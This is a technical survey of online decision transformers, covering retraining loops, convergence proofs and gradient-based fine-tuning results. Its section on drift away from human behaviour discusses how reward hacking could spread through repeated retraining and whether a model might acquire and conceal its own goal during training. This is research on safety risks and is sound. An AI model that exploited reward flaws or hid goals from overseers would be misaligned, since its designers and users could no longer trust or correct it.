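Online training changed nothing on HalfCheetah, although there was room for improvement: SAC reached 55.73 in the same number of steps without any offline data. On HalfCheetah's medium data, all three sources of preference are weak or missing, because the buffer keeps every episode, the episodes all have the same length, and earlier experiments found that the decision transformer hardly responds to its target. This explanation fits the HalfCheetah result but does not predict the gains elsewhere. For example, the buffer keeps only about half of Hopper's medium-replay episodes, yet the gain there was just 2.25.

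The published gains compare online runs with offline models that had more pretraining, so they do not measure the change within a run. The offline models received 100,000 pretraining updates, while the online runs started from models with 5,000 to 10,000. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, measured gains from the start of each run. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the score rose 19.23 points to 42.27, the same level that full offline training reaches. On Hopper's medium data, it rose 48.69 points to 97.84, far above the fully trained offline model's score.

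In HalfCheetah, 200,000 steps amount to 200 episodes, so 800 of the 1,000 episodes in the buffer still come from the original data. Meanwhile, the model receives 60,000 further updates. Much of the improvement within a HalfCheetah run therefore probably comes from completing the offline training.

### Later runs and the best recorded episode

Yan and colleagues continued for up to 500,000 steps, with five seeds. Luo and Zhu trained for even more iterations, with three seeds. The last column gives the highest return of any recorded episode. These values come from the dataset statistics in *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023), except the one for Walker's medium-replay data, which is converted from the raw return in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*.

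| Dataset | Zheng and colleagues | Yan and colleagues | Luo and Zhu | Best recorded episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 97.5 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 88.9 | 83.3 | 87.7 | 99 |
| Walker, medium | 76.8 | 75.6 | 76.5 | 92 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 76.9 | 77.2 | 74.2 | 90 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 42.3 | – | 45 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 40.4 | 41.5 | – | 42 |
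| Ant, medium | 90.8 | 88.1 | 90.7 | 107 |

The three groups agree closely, and longer training did not raise the scores. In every row, the model's average return is below that of the best recorded episode, so none of these runs shows more than imitation by the stitching test from the opening section. On Hopper's medium data, the model improved from an average of 67 to almost the return of the best episode it had been given. SAC's score of 55.73 on HalfCheetah is well above that of the best episode in either dataset.

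The loop can score higher than its starting data when those data are very poor. Hopper's random data average 1.2 points with a standard deviation of 1.2, and the online decision transformer reached 29.1 in Yan and colleagues' runs and 30.4 in Luo and Zhu's. The new episodes must have supplied better examples than the old ones. But 30 points is still poor, and on HalfCheetah's random data the score did not improve. On six datasets for a simulated robotic hand, Luo and Zhu's online runs averaged 8.1 points, while a decision transformer without online training averaged 13.6.

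The online decision transformer and IQL have close totals, but this also depends on the length of training. In Luo and Zhu's longer runs on the medium and medium-replay data for Hopper, Walker and Ant, IQL averaged 102.2 and the online decision transformer averaged 85.1.

### After online training, the target hardly matters

Zheng and colleagues varied the target return of a Hopper model before and after online training. After pretraining on medium data, the achieved return rose with the target up to a target of about 0.85, apparently as a fraction of the expert's return. After online training, the achieved return was already near its maximum at a target of about 0.1. Only exceptionally high targets changed the return, making it slightly lower and more variable. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has concentrated on a single policy.

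Their explanation assumes that training converges, which they did not prove. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) gave guarantees for environments close to deterministic. Once the model's own episodes have replaced the offline ones, every episode in the buffer comes from one policy, the model's behaviour at the exploration target. Relabelling gives these episodes different returns, but the same policy chose the actions under every label. The model therefore learns much the same behaviour for each target.

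The earlier example with a random outcome illustrates this. Action A earns 10 points in 20% of cases and action B in 60%, and both otherwise earn nothing. The table gives the share of episodes in which the newly trained model earns 10 points, calculated with the reweighting formula for buffers filled by three different policies.

| Policy that filled the buffer | New model with a target of 10 | New model with a target of 0 |
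|---|---|---|
| Chooses B 10% of the time | 30% | 22% |
| Chooses B 98% of the time | 60% | 58% |
| Chooses B 2% of the time | 22% | 20% |

The target makes a difference of eight percentage points with the mixed record in the first row, but only about two points when one action fills almost the whole buffer, even though the model is perfectly trained.

The initial selection may contribute to the effect in Hopper, because it removes more than half of the medium episodes, including all those with the lowest returns. The buffer then has few examples of how to earn a low return when the target is low.

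A model that ignores its target is evidence of uniform training data, whether the behaviour in those data is good or bad. Such a model looks like a maximiser if it always earns a high return, but the one in the last row of the table ignores its target just as much and nearly always chooses the worse action. Users also lose the ability to adjust the model's level of play, so someone who asks the online-trained Hopper model for a mediocre run will usually get one of its best.

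## Whether repeated retraining on its own episodes maximises return

Conditioning on a target return once moves the policy only part of the way towards better actions, but these small moves can add up if the model repeatedly plays new episodes and trains on them. Under some conditions this loop becomes an optimiser, even though every step is imitation. It optimises the chance of earning the target return, which is not always the same as optimising expected return. A model that has concentrated on a single policy may have found the best one or may be stuck with a poor one.

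### The two-action example with fresh episodes

In the earlier example with a random outcome, action A earns 10 points in 20% of cases and action B in 60%; otherwise, both earn nothing. The recorded players chose A 90% of the time, and a model with a target of 10 chooses it 75% of the time. If this model plays 1,000 new episodes, it chooses A 750 times and B 250 times, and each action succeeds 150 times. A new model that imitates these 300 successes chooses each action half the time. The table shows further rounds of this procedure, each with new episodes and a target of 10.

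| Policy | Chooses A | Chooses B | Earns 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original players | 90% | 10% | 24% |
| After one round | 75% | 25% | 30% |
| After two rounds | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| After three rounds | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| After four rounds | 10% | 90% | 56% |

Further training on the original episodes would have left A at 75%, because 180 of their 240 successes began with A. The new episodes contain a different mix of successes because a different policy chose the actions. Each round multiplies the odds of B by the ratio of the success rates:

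$$\frac{\pi_{n+1}(B)}{\pi_{n+1}(A)}=\frac{0.6}{0.2}\cdot\frac{\pi_n(B)}{\pi_n(A)} .$$

The odds of choosing the better action triple each round, so the success rate approaches 60%, the best possible. The loop is much slower when the actions have similar success rates. In Russo's example, where the rates are 49.5% and 50.5%, it takes about 230 rounds to go from choosing the better action half the time to choosing it 99% of the time.

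All of this improvement comes from selecting episodes by their return. If the model imitated all 1,000 of its new episodes without regard to return, it would keep choosing A 75% of the time. More generally, according to a comment under *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, the gradient updates cancel out on average when a model trains on its own samples, so any improvement has to come from the environment's response.

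Keeping old episodes in the training data slows the loop. If half the episodes in the second update are the original ones, A makes up 82.5% of the mixture, and its share falls only to about 61% instead of 50%. If the program keeps this half permanently, the share of A settles at about 36% and the success rate at 45%. In Zheng and colleagues' HalfCheetah runs, most of the buffer was still original data at the end, so those runs covered only the earliest stage of the loop.

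### Reward-weighted regression and the cross-entropy method

Reward-weighted regression, an older algorithm, uses nearly the same loop. The learner plays a batch of episodes with its current policy $\pi_n$ and then imitates its own actions, giving each a weight equal to the return $R$ that followed:

$$\pi_{n+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{\pi_n}\big[R\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

An action followed by a return of 10 counts ten times as much as one followed by a return of 1. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, showed that the solution is

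$$\pi_{n+1}(a\mid s)=\pi_n(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q^{\pi_n}(s,a)}{V^{\pi_n}(s)},$$

where $Q^{\pi_n}(s,a)$ is the expected return after action $a$ under the current policy, and $V^{\pi_n}(s)$ is its average over the actions that this policy takes. In the two-action example, $Q$ is 2 for A and 6 for B, and $V$ is 2.4. The new share of A is 0.9 × 2 / 2.4, or 75%, so reward-weighted regression would produce the same table.

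Štrupl and colleagues proved that an update never lowers the expected return from any state, and raises it wherever the policy mixes actions of different value. For a single choice, the gain is the variance of $Q$ divided by $V$. In the first round this is 1.44 / 2.4 = 0.6, which takes the average return from 2.4 to 3. They also proved that the policy converges to the best one. In problems with finitely many states and actions, the remaining error eventually shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence.

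The proof assumes unlimited data, a policy that can take any form, and positive rewards, though it can be extended to rewards of zero. If some rewards are negative, the user has to add a constant, which slows learning. Adding 10 points to every return in the example changes the weights from 2 and 6 to 12 and 16, so the odds of B rise by a third per round instead of tripling.

The guarantee also covers return conditioning when the target return is the same in every episode. If the actual reward is replaced with a reward of 1 for hitting the target and 0 for missing it, $Q$ becomes the probability of hitting the target, and the formula above becomes the reweighting formula for return conditioning. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the loop therefore converges to the policy most likely to achieve the target return.

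The cross-entropy method, a related technique, draws many candidates from a probability distribution, keeps the best-scoring share, fits a new distribution to those, and repeats. If each candidate is one episode, this amounts to percentile cloning with fresh data in every round. The method finds the best candidate if the scores involve no chance, samples are unlimited, and the distribution can fit the selected candidates exactly. Keeping the top 10% then multiplies the best candidate's probability by ten in each round until no other is left, so a candidate that starts at one in a thousand takes three rounds. With few samples, the method may never draw the best candidate.

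### When hitting the target lowers the average

In another example, action C pays 10 points half the time and otherwise nothing, while action D always pays 9. Players who choose each action half the time average 7 points, and a quarter of their episodes earn 10. With a target of 10, the model imitates only those episodes, all of which began with C. It therefore always chooses C and averages 5 points. Further rounds of retraining change nothing, because this policy already has the highest possible chance of earning 10.

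The loop has doubled the chance of hitting the target but lowered the expected return from 7 to 5. A slightly lower target would have avoided this, as in the earlier game with a safe action and a gamble. Maximising the chance of hitting the target also maximises expected return if there are only two possible returns and the target is the higher one, as in the example with A and B. The same is true if nothing depends on chance and the target is the best achievable return.

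Reward-weighted regression correctly chooses D here, because it weights each action by its average return, which is 5 for C and 9 for D. The share of C falls from 50% to 36%, 24% and 15% in the first three rounds, and the average return rises from 7 to 8.4. The method loses this advantage if the user transforms the returns unsuitably. Some versions weight actions by the exponential of the return to keep the weights positive. This weight is $e^{9}$, about 8,100, for D but averages about 11,000 for C, so the learner converges to C. Štrupl and colleagues show that such transformations can change which policy is optimal, contrary to an earlier claim.

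For the cross-entropy method, the result depends on the share of episodes it keeps. If it keeps the top 20%, it selects only winning episodes of C. If it keeps the top 60%, it also keeps many episodes of D, so C's share falls from 50% to 42% and then to 35%. The threshold is 50%, C's chance of winning. Scoring each action by its average return over many episodes would remove the problem, because luck would no longer affect the ranking.

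*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) describes when a buffer that favours high returns can do harm and when it helps. It can do harm if high returns are unlikely even with the best play, moderate returns are easy to get, and attempts at a high return often end badly. It helps if the only returns are 0 and 1. The buffer then fills with episodes in which the agent aimed for 1 and got it, and the algorithm becomes reward-weighted regression.

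None of these formulas exactly describes the online decision transformer, because it collects episodes using a target of twice the expert's return, which no episode reaches. If the network responds to that target as it would to the highest return in the buffer, it will choose C as soon as the buffer contains an episode in which choosing C won.

### Actions that nobody tries

Each round multiplies an action's old probability by a ratio, so an action with a probability of zero stays at zero. If the original players had always chosen A, the success rate would stay at 20%. Štrupl and colleagues note that a deterministic policy no longer changes under reward-weighted regression, whether or not it is good.

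With limited data, the loop can also lose a good action it has already tried. Suppose the policy chooses B 1% of the time and plays 100 episodes per round. There is about a 55% chance that none of these episodes contains a successful B. If that happens, a model that fits the successes exactly will never choose B again.

One remedy is to make some choices at random. If a coin toss between the two actions replaces 10% of the policy's choices, each action keeps a share of at least 5%. The share of A then settles at about 7% and the success rate at 57% from any starting point, even one with no trials of B. The random choices lower the success rate by three percentage points compared with the best policy. In the online decision transformer, the entropy limit keeps some randomness in the policy's choices.

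Exploration can also make up for the inability to stitch. In the two-round game, where the data contain only "take then pass" and "pass then take", a player who occasionally deviates will eventually take twice. This produces an episode with a return of 8, which the next model can imitate. The loop then finds the better plan without dynamic programming, but only after the player has played it in full.

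Luck of this kind becomes rare in long episodes. If a plan needs ten unusual moves and the policy makes each 5% of the time, the plan occurs about once in 10 trillion episodes. The task is much easier if each unusual move raises the return on its own, because the policy can then learn them one at a time as the target return rises.

### When the model plays with several targets

The guarantee from reward-weighted regression holds only if every episode aims for the same target. Eysenbach and colleagues' example with outcomes X and Y showed that training can make a policy worse if the user asks for different outcomes and the program then relabels and merges the episodes. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) proved in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* that further rounds of training cannot always correct this.

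The demonstration has one move, two actions and two possible end states, both numbered 0 and 1. Each action leads to the state with the same number with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise to the other state. The user asks for each state half the time. The best policy always picks the action with the same number as the requested state, and succeeds with probability $\alpha$.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the model starts with this best policy. It plays each action in half of its episodes. Among the episodes that ended in state 0, 60% began with action 0 and the other 40% reached it by luck. After retraining, a model that is asked for state 0 therefore chooses action 0 only 60% of the time. Its success rate is

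$$0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52,$$

compared with 0.60 before. The merged episodes still contain each action equally often, so every later round gives 52% again. A model that starts with random actions rises from 50% to the same 52%. Štrupl and colleagues confirmed this with 10,000 episodes per round. The "diverge" in their title means that the policy does not converge to the best one. In this example it settles immediately, but in the wrong place.

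They also proved, more generally, that relabelling and merging can never converge to the best policy when a state has one move left, two goals have no best action in common there, and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. The new policy for each goal is the merged policy multiplied by the actions' success rates, which differ by a factor of only 1.5 when $\alpha=0.6$. Choosing action 0 for state 0 99% of the time would therefore require 66 times as many 0s as 1s in the merged data, while choosing action 1 equally reliably for state 1 would require the reverse ratio.

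The problem disappears if the program trains only on episodes that reached the state the user had asked for. Štrupl and colleagues (2025) show that this restriction turns the algorithm into reward-weighted regression. In the example, a model that starts with random actions would choose the right action 60%, 69%, 77% and 84% of the time after the first four rounds, and its success rate would approach 60%. However, it would discard between 40% and 50% of its episodes.

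Zheng and colleagues' online decision transformer could not use this filter, because no episode reaches its exploration target. But it starts every episode with the same target, so, unlike this example, it doesn't merge episodes with different target returns.

### Guarantees for environments with little chance

The loss from relabelling shrinks as the environment becomes more predictable. In the example with two end states, the success rate settles 8 percentage points below the best possible for $\alpha=0.9$ and 1 point below it for $\alpha=0.99$. Štrupl and colleagues (2025) investigate how far this holds in general, and whether small amounts of chance could accumulate into a large loss over repeated rounds.

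They analyse an idealised algorithm that includes upside-down reinforcement learning and, with some simplifications, the online decision transformer. The assumptions are:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Data are unlimited, and the policy can take any form.
- The starting policy gives every action some probability.
- The program draws its targets from a distribution that does not change between rounds.
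- Each round uses only new episodes, so there is no buffer.

To include the online decision transformer, they also fix the episode length and define the state as the recent history together with the rewards so far.

After one round of retraining in a deterministic environment, the model is certain to reach any target that is achievable from the situations it encounters. This policy is "optimal" in the paper's sense, which means that it matches the target. It maximises return only if the user asks for the highest achievable return. One round is enough partly because the starting policy tries every action, so its episodes already include examples of every possible result.

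If the environment is only slightly random, the model still hits its targets nearly as often as possible after any finite number of retraining rounds. The shortfall goes to zero as the environment approaches a deterministic one. The total probability of the good actions cannot change abruptly, even though the policy can, for example by switching from one equally good action to another. This stability can fail when the environment is not close to deterministic. Štrupl and colleagues construct a random environment in which an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities makes the success rate jump after two rounds.

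They could prove stability over an unlimited number of rounds only in two special cases, and the general case remains open. In the first case, episodes can start in any of the relevant situations. In the second, each of those situations has only one best action. They tested the second case with an online decision transformer in a small grid world, and remark that environments that meet this condition seem to be rare.

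They could remove these restrictions by mixing in random actions. After each round, the policy becomes

$$\pi_{n+1}=(1-\epsilon)\,\pi_{\text{imitation}}+\frac{\epsilon}{|\mathcal A|},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. This resembles the entropy limit of the online decision transformer, though it is not the same. The policy now stays close to its ideal limit in any nearly deterministic environment, however many rounds it trains for. That limit falls short of the best policy because of the random actions. With four actions, one of them best, and $\epsilon=0.1$, the best action has a probability of 92.5%.

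A smaller $\epsilon$ gives a better limit but requires an environment with even less randomness. For episodes of ten moves with the settings above, the paper's explicit bound gives no guarantee unless randomness affects far fewer than one move in a billion billion. This worst-case bound may be very loose, but it offers no practical assurance for tasks with noticeable randomness.

In practice, the online decision transformer also has a finite buffer, a neural network and a target return outside its data. Zheng and colleagues describe a convergence guarantee for their algorithm as an open question. The return levelled off in an example run on Hopper, and they point to research on optimisation problems in which the model influences its own training data, where training converges to a fixed point under certain conditions. But a fixed point need not be a good policy. In the two-action example,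 always choosing A is a fixed point with a success rate of 20%.

### Drift away from human behaviour

If the original episodes come from people, retraining gradually replaces human behaviour with the model's own. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* asks whether this could make the model unsafe. The essay presents its argument as suggestive but good enough to justify experiments.

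It begins with a model trained only on human episodes. Such a model is unlikely to engage in reward hacking, earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, because people rarely do this in the data. It also does not have to learn by dangerous trial and error, because it trains offline. But it cannot do much better than the best human players. Training it further with policy gradients could overcome this limit but, according to the essay, would probably destroy the safety advantages.

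Retraining on the model's own episodes is meant as a compromise. The model explores by varying human behaviour, and a new behaviour has to become common in the data before the model fully adopts it. People might notice the first attempts at deception or reward hacking and give them a low reward before such behaviour becomes normal. The essay concedes that, with enough online training, the model could come to treat such behaviour as normal and highly rewarded.

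How slow the drift would be depends on the target return. In a reply to a comment on the essay, its author considers a store of 10,000 episodes and a target in the top 5% of recorded returns. One episode happens to contain a hack and earns far more than any other episode. It is one of the 500 episodes in the top 5%, so a model that imitates these 500 equally will hack in 0.2% of its new episodes.

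To extend this calculation, suppose the program adds one episode at a time, removes the oldest, and retrains the model perfectly each time. On average, the number of hacks in the store then grows by 0.2% per episode. After about 2,000 episodes it reaches 50, and one new episode in ten is a hack. After about 3,100 it reaches 500, and nearly all new episodes are hacks. People would have about 50 examples to notice before hacks made up a tenth of the model's play, but then only about 1,100 more episodes to act before hacks made up nearly all of it. If the program replaced the whole store in every round, the share of hacks would go from 0.2% to 4% and then to 80%.

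The essay suggests drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human episodes. This limited the drift in the two-action example, but it would not stop the hack here, because 500 hacks are enough to fill the top 5% of the store even if half the data is human. Human episodes restrain the model only while the target is a return that people earned. A fixed target at that level would offer more protection, because the model would then not imitate a hack that earns far more.

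With more aggressive targets, the change could be almost immediate. If the program weights returns exponentially, a single very high return can outweigh all the others. The online decision transformer sets its target at twice the expert's return, which may have a similar effect if the network responds by imitating the highest-return episode in its buffer. The essay's argument for slow drift therefore does not extend to the algorithm that Zheng and colleagues tested.

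The commenter disputes that the drift would be slow even with a percentile target. The commenter argues that a capable model learns how its environment works, so one successful hack could be enough to change its strategy. The model might also come to estimate that returns are far more spread out than it had previously estimated, and raise its estimate of the top 5% accordingly. The reply under the essay is that the program calculates the percentile from the stored episodes, not from the model's estimates. The model learns to behave like the past episodes that reached the target, rather than searching for a way to reach it.

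In the terms used here, the commenter expects matching and the reply expects reproduction. The training loss supports the reply, because a model that hacked in every episode would predict the other 499 episodes very badly. But this argument assumes a perfectly trained model. A real network also generalises, and the loss does not determine what it does in situations the data do not cover.

The essay raises several objections of its own. A model may behave in new ways when its inputs are new. Its internal representation of human behaviour may be so unfamiliar to us that a small change inside it leads to strange actions. Harmful behaviour may differ from acceptable behaviour in only a few actions, so it could appear suddenly. And nothing in the method prevents a model from acquiring its own goal and concealing it during training. One comment adds that imitators tend to accumulate errors. A model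 that accidentally gets too close to a vase has no example of what to do next, because careful people avoided that situation.

More accurate imitation of people should make the model's behaviour safer, but the model will also discover fewer new strategies. The essay raises the question of whether ordinary imitation errors would provide enough exploration without an entropy limit.

It proposes several experiments, with models trained by policy gradients under a Kullback–Leibler penalty for comparison:

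- Train the model on human demonstrations in small grid worlds that allow reward hacking. In one of them, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can put a bucket on its head instead. Record which unwanted behaviours appear during online training, and whether they spread slowly or suddenly.
- Train a model to write summaries that score highly with a fixed model of human preferences. In earlier work, this led to summaries that people did not like. Measure how quickly the same happens with a percentile target.
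- Test whether the model discovers a known bug in Qbert that gives unlimited points.
- Extend the online training in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, and see whether the model clearly overtakes other methods.

A commenter suggests NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, with extra exploits added to see whether the model finds them.

The longer runs by Yan and colleagues and by Luo and Zhu come close to the last experiment on the list. In these runs, the online decision transformer did not overtake other methods, and on the medium and medium-replay data its average return stayed below the return of the best recorded episode. This weakens the hope that repeated retraining would lift a model well above its demonstrators. The runs provide little evidence about safety, because they were not designed to show whether the model would exploit a flaw in its reward.

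## Training online with reinforcement-learning gradients instead

The online decision transformer improves only if its own play happens to produce better episodes to imitate. A reinforcement-learning gradient instead shifts the model's actions toward higher return. In 2024, Yan and colleagues added such a gradient to the imitation loss, and in January 2026 Luo and Zhu dropped the imitation loss from online training. Both groups reported much higher scores, especially after pretraining on poor data. But the target return loses its meaning as training follows reward more directly.

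### Two different derivatives

A decision transformer learns how the recorded action $a$ varies with the return $R$ that followed, which is roughly the derivative $\partial a/\partial R$. Improving an action requires $\partial R/\partial a$, which is how the return varies with the action. Yan and colleagues argue that the model cannot easily obtain $\partial R/\partial a$ from $\partial a/\partial R$.

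If an action has a single component and the return always rises with it, the derivative of the action with respect to the return is the inverse of the derivative of the return with respect to the action. For example, if pushing a lever 0.1 further earns one more point, raising the target return by one point means pushing it 0.1 further. This relationship fails if two different pushes earn the same return, or if the action consists of 24 joint positions and the return is one number. It also fails for targets above the recorded returns, where the model has no examples.

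Their test case has one decision, an action between −1 and 1, and no chance:

$$R(a)=\begin{cases}(a+1)^2 & \text{if } a\le 0\\ 1-2a & \text{if } a>0.\end{cases}$$

The best action is 0, which earns 1. The training data contain 100 actions between −1 and −0.95 and 28 between 0.5 and 1, so no recorded return exceeds 0.0025. (The appendix prints 0.95 without the minus sign, but the main text puts all the actions near the two ends.) The imitation loss therefore does not determine the action for a target return of 1. A value function fitted to the same data increases towards the middle of the action range from both sides, and new trials can correct it as training continues.

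Each learner then had 16 rounds of 64 new trials. The online decision transformer never found the peak. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which follows the slope of a learned value function, found it quickly, both alone and combined with the imitation loss.

The learners explored only by adding noise of at most 0.01 to their actions. With much wider noise, the online decision transformer would soon have tried an action near 0, and relabelling would have turned it into a correct example. The test therefore shows that imitation depends on finding the good action by chance. Wider noise makes this easy with one action component, but it is much harder with the 24 to 30 components of the simulated robotic hand.

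Yan and colleagues tried to help the online decision transformer explore on the hand tasks. They started the target return at the average recorded return and closed 1% of the gap to the final target after each episode, but this did not work. They also let an expert policy play the first part of each episode, and the model still failed to learn to hammer in a nail.

Their theoretical argument is weaker. It starts from the bound by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, in which the possible shortfall grows with $1/\alpha_f$, and shows that $1/\alpha_f$ grows faster than the target. They conclude that the achieved return must fall as the target rises. But a larger upper bound on the shortfall allows the return to fall without requiring it to. In a deterministic environment, such as their own test case, the bound is zero for every return that the data cover and places no limit on the shortfall for other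 returns.

Yan and colleagues also identify a case in which conditioning does follow the value of actions. Suppose the returns after each action have a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of its mean, with the same scale $\sigma$ for every action. For any target above all the means, $P(R\mid s,a)$ is then proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$. Conditioning multiplies each action's past frequency by this factor, so it favours actions with a high average return. Yan and colleagues call the assumption impractical. Also, the further the target lies above the returns in the data, the fewer episodes there are to estimate these probabilities from.

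### Adding the slope of a value function

Their remedy uses TD3, a more stable successor to DDPG. If $\mu(s,R)$ is the model's action for a relabelled return $R$, leaving out the history, the loss for one recorded action $a$ is

$$\|\mu(s,R)-a\|^2-\alpha\,Q\big(s,\mu(s,R)\big),\qquad \alpha=0.1 .$$

The first term is the usual imitation loss, and the second favours actions with a higher estimated value. TD3 trains two value functions with the Bellman equation and uses the lower of their estimates to limit overestimation. Both functions take only the current state and action as input, so their estimates do not depend on the target return.

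If $Q$ is nearly linear near the recorded action $a$, the loss is lowest at $\mu=a+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\partial Q/\partial a$. The value function sets the direction of this step, and the imitation term keeps it small. In the one-decision test, the slope at 0.75 is −2, so the model learns to play 0.75 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.65. If it plays and then imitates 0.65, the next update takes it to 0.55, and it comes close to the best action after about seven updates.

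The table gives average scores from five seeds after up to 500,000 online steps on the running tasks and a million on the others. The second column of scores is for a decision transformer trained online with only TD3 gradients.

| Data | Online decision transformer | TD3 gradient only | Both | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, random (4 datasets) | 17.6 | 69.4 | 66.3 | 22.8 |
| Running, medium and medium-replay (8) | 73.9 | 96.8 | 99.4 | 72.5 |
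| Robotic hand (12) | 38.7 | 27.4 | 87.8 | 61.1 |
| AntMaze (6) | 2.7 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 73.8 |

(The paper prints 31.85 for the TD3 gradient alone on the hand tasks, but its twelve scores average 27.4.)

The gradient helped most on the random data, which contain only poor episodes. On HalfCheetah, where the random episodes average 0.1 points, the online decision transformer ended at 2.2 and the combined method at 59.4. The combined method also outperformed the best recorded episode in several datasets. On HalfCheetah's medium data, it averaged 76.9, while the best recorded episode scored 45. The online decision transformer never beat the best recorded episode on the medium and medium-replay data. One exception to the combined method's advantage is Hopper's medium data, where it scored 89.1 and the online decision transformer 97.8.

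The imitation term made little difference on the running tasks, but on the hand tasks it prevented the model from losing what it had learned offline. After pretraining on expert demonstrations of moving a ball, the model trained with only TD3 gradients fell from 107 points to 0.4, while the model trained with both TD3 gradients and the imitation term still scored 91.

The maze results are less reliable. In the small maze, the online decision transformer dropped from 54 to 15.9 points in these runs, but Zheng and colleagues measured about 89, as did Luo and Zhu. The combined method scored 0 on both large-maze datasets, while IQL scored 51 and 71.

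The choice of gradient also matters. When DDPG replaced TD3, the combined method averaged 22.9 on the twelve running datasets, well below the 55.1 averaged by imitation alone. Yan and colleagues estimate that the TD3 version takes about 20% longer to train than the online decision transformer.

### Why relabelling breaks the importance ratio

Yan and colleagues also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy gradient method, but it did not work. They attributed the failure to the difference between the inputs used for playing and for training. Luo and Zhu traced the problem to hindsight return relabelling.

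A policy gradient needs actions sampled from the current policy, but after the first update the stored actions come from an older one. PPO corrects for this with an importance ratio,

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s,g)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s,g)},$$

where $g$ is the return-to-go token. If the old policy chose an action 40% of the time and the new one chooses it 50% of the time, each recorded instance counts 1.25 times. PPO then maximises the average of

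$$\min\big(wA,\;\operatorname{clip}(w,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the clip function limits $w$ to the given range. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a good action gets no further encouragement once its ratio passes 1.2.

The correction works only if the denominator is the probability the model gave the action when it chose it. Suppose a game has one round, in which a take earns 4 and a draw earns 2 on average. With a high exploration target, the model draws 80% of the time. If the target were instead any return it actually earns, it would draw 10% of the time. The model plays 100 games with the high target, and the program then relabels each game with the return it earned.

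| | Rounds played | Ratio after relabelling | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 80 | 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 |
| Take | 20 | 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 |

At the lower target, the policy earns 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8 points on average. The correct ratios give the same average from the 100 rounds, since (80 × 0.125 × 2 + 20 × 4.5 × 4) / 100 = 3.8. The ratios after relabelling give (80 × 2 + 20 × 4) / 100 = 2.4, which is the average for the high target, so the program trains the policy at the lower target on an estimate for the policy at the high target.

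With continuous actions, the ratio also becomes unstable. Suppose a one-component action has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean of 0.5 for the high target and 0.2 for the lower one. An action of 0.5 is typical of the first distribution but far out in the tail of the second. If an update moves the lower mean to 0.25, the ratio for this action rises from 1 to about 4. Under the original label, moving the mean by the same amount would change the ratio only to 0.88. With three such components, as in Hopper, the ratio would rise to about 60.

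Luo and Zhu compared training with and without relabelling. With relabelling, the importance ratios fluctuated wildly, the Hopper model improved for a while and then collapsed, and the robotic hand never learned to open a door. Training was more stable without it, and scores were much better. The imitation loss and TD3 do not use importance ratios, so relabelling does not cause this problem for them.

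### Groups of short continuations

The main method of Luo and Zhu, GRPO-DT, adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers developed for language models. GRPO makes several attempts at the same problem and judges each against the group's average, so it needs no value function. In its original form, it gives every step of an attempt the same credit. This failed on Ant's medium data, where one episode can contain both good and bad actions. GRPO-DT therefore compares short pieces of episodes:

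1. The model plays an episode with a fixed high target, such as 7,200 in Hopper, and the program keeps that label.
2. From 16 stored episodes, the program picks four reset points each, preferring states where the model's action distribution is wide.
3. It resets the simulator to each of these states and plays eight continuations with randomly sampled actions, for 15 steps in the running tasks. It then continues each one with the mean action for another 200 to 400 steps, to find out where the first steps lead.
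4. It calculates each continuation's discounted return $R_i$ and its advantage within the group, $A_i=(R_i-\text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$.
5. It updates the policy on the sampled steps only, with a clipped importance ratio, a small penalty for moving away from a recent copy of the policy, and a floor on entropy.

If four continuations earned 90, 100, 100 and 110, their advantages would be −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. In the running tasks, the program discards continuations within 2 points of the group's mean, so it would train only on the first and last.

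The importance ratio for a whole continuation is the product of the ratios at each step. If all 15 steps have a ratio of 1.02, the product is 1.35, which exceeds the clipping limit even though no single step is close to it. The product worked better than separate ratios for each step, and better than the geometric mean, which would be 1.02 in this example. Luo and Zhu suggest that the product removes outdated continuations sooner and allows larger updates from recent ones.

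They also built PPO-DT, which keeps the original target but uses whole episodes, a learned value function and a separate ratio for each step. It does not need resets. The table gives average scores over three seeds, from runs that lasted longer than those of Yan and colleagues and did not include HalfCheetah.

| Data | Online decision transformer | With TD3 | PPO-DT | GRPO-DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
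| Running, random (3 datasets) | 20.1 | 82.3 | 107.7 | 106.7 |
| Running, medium and medium-replay (6) | 85.1 | 111.2 | 116.7 | 129.6 |
| Robotic hand (6) | 8.1 | 97.9 | 65.2 | 109.2 |
| Small AntMaze (2) | 76.5 | 99.5 | 23.5 | 96.9 |

GRPO-DT scored 158.3 on Walker's medium data, where the best recorded episode scored 92. But on Hopper's medium-replay data, it scored 83.6 with a standard deviation of 20.8, while the TD3 version scored 107.9. PPO-DT did well on every running dataset but scored 0 in one version of the small maze and close to 0 on one of the door datasets.

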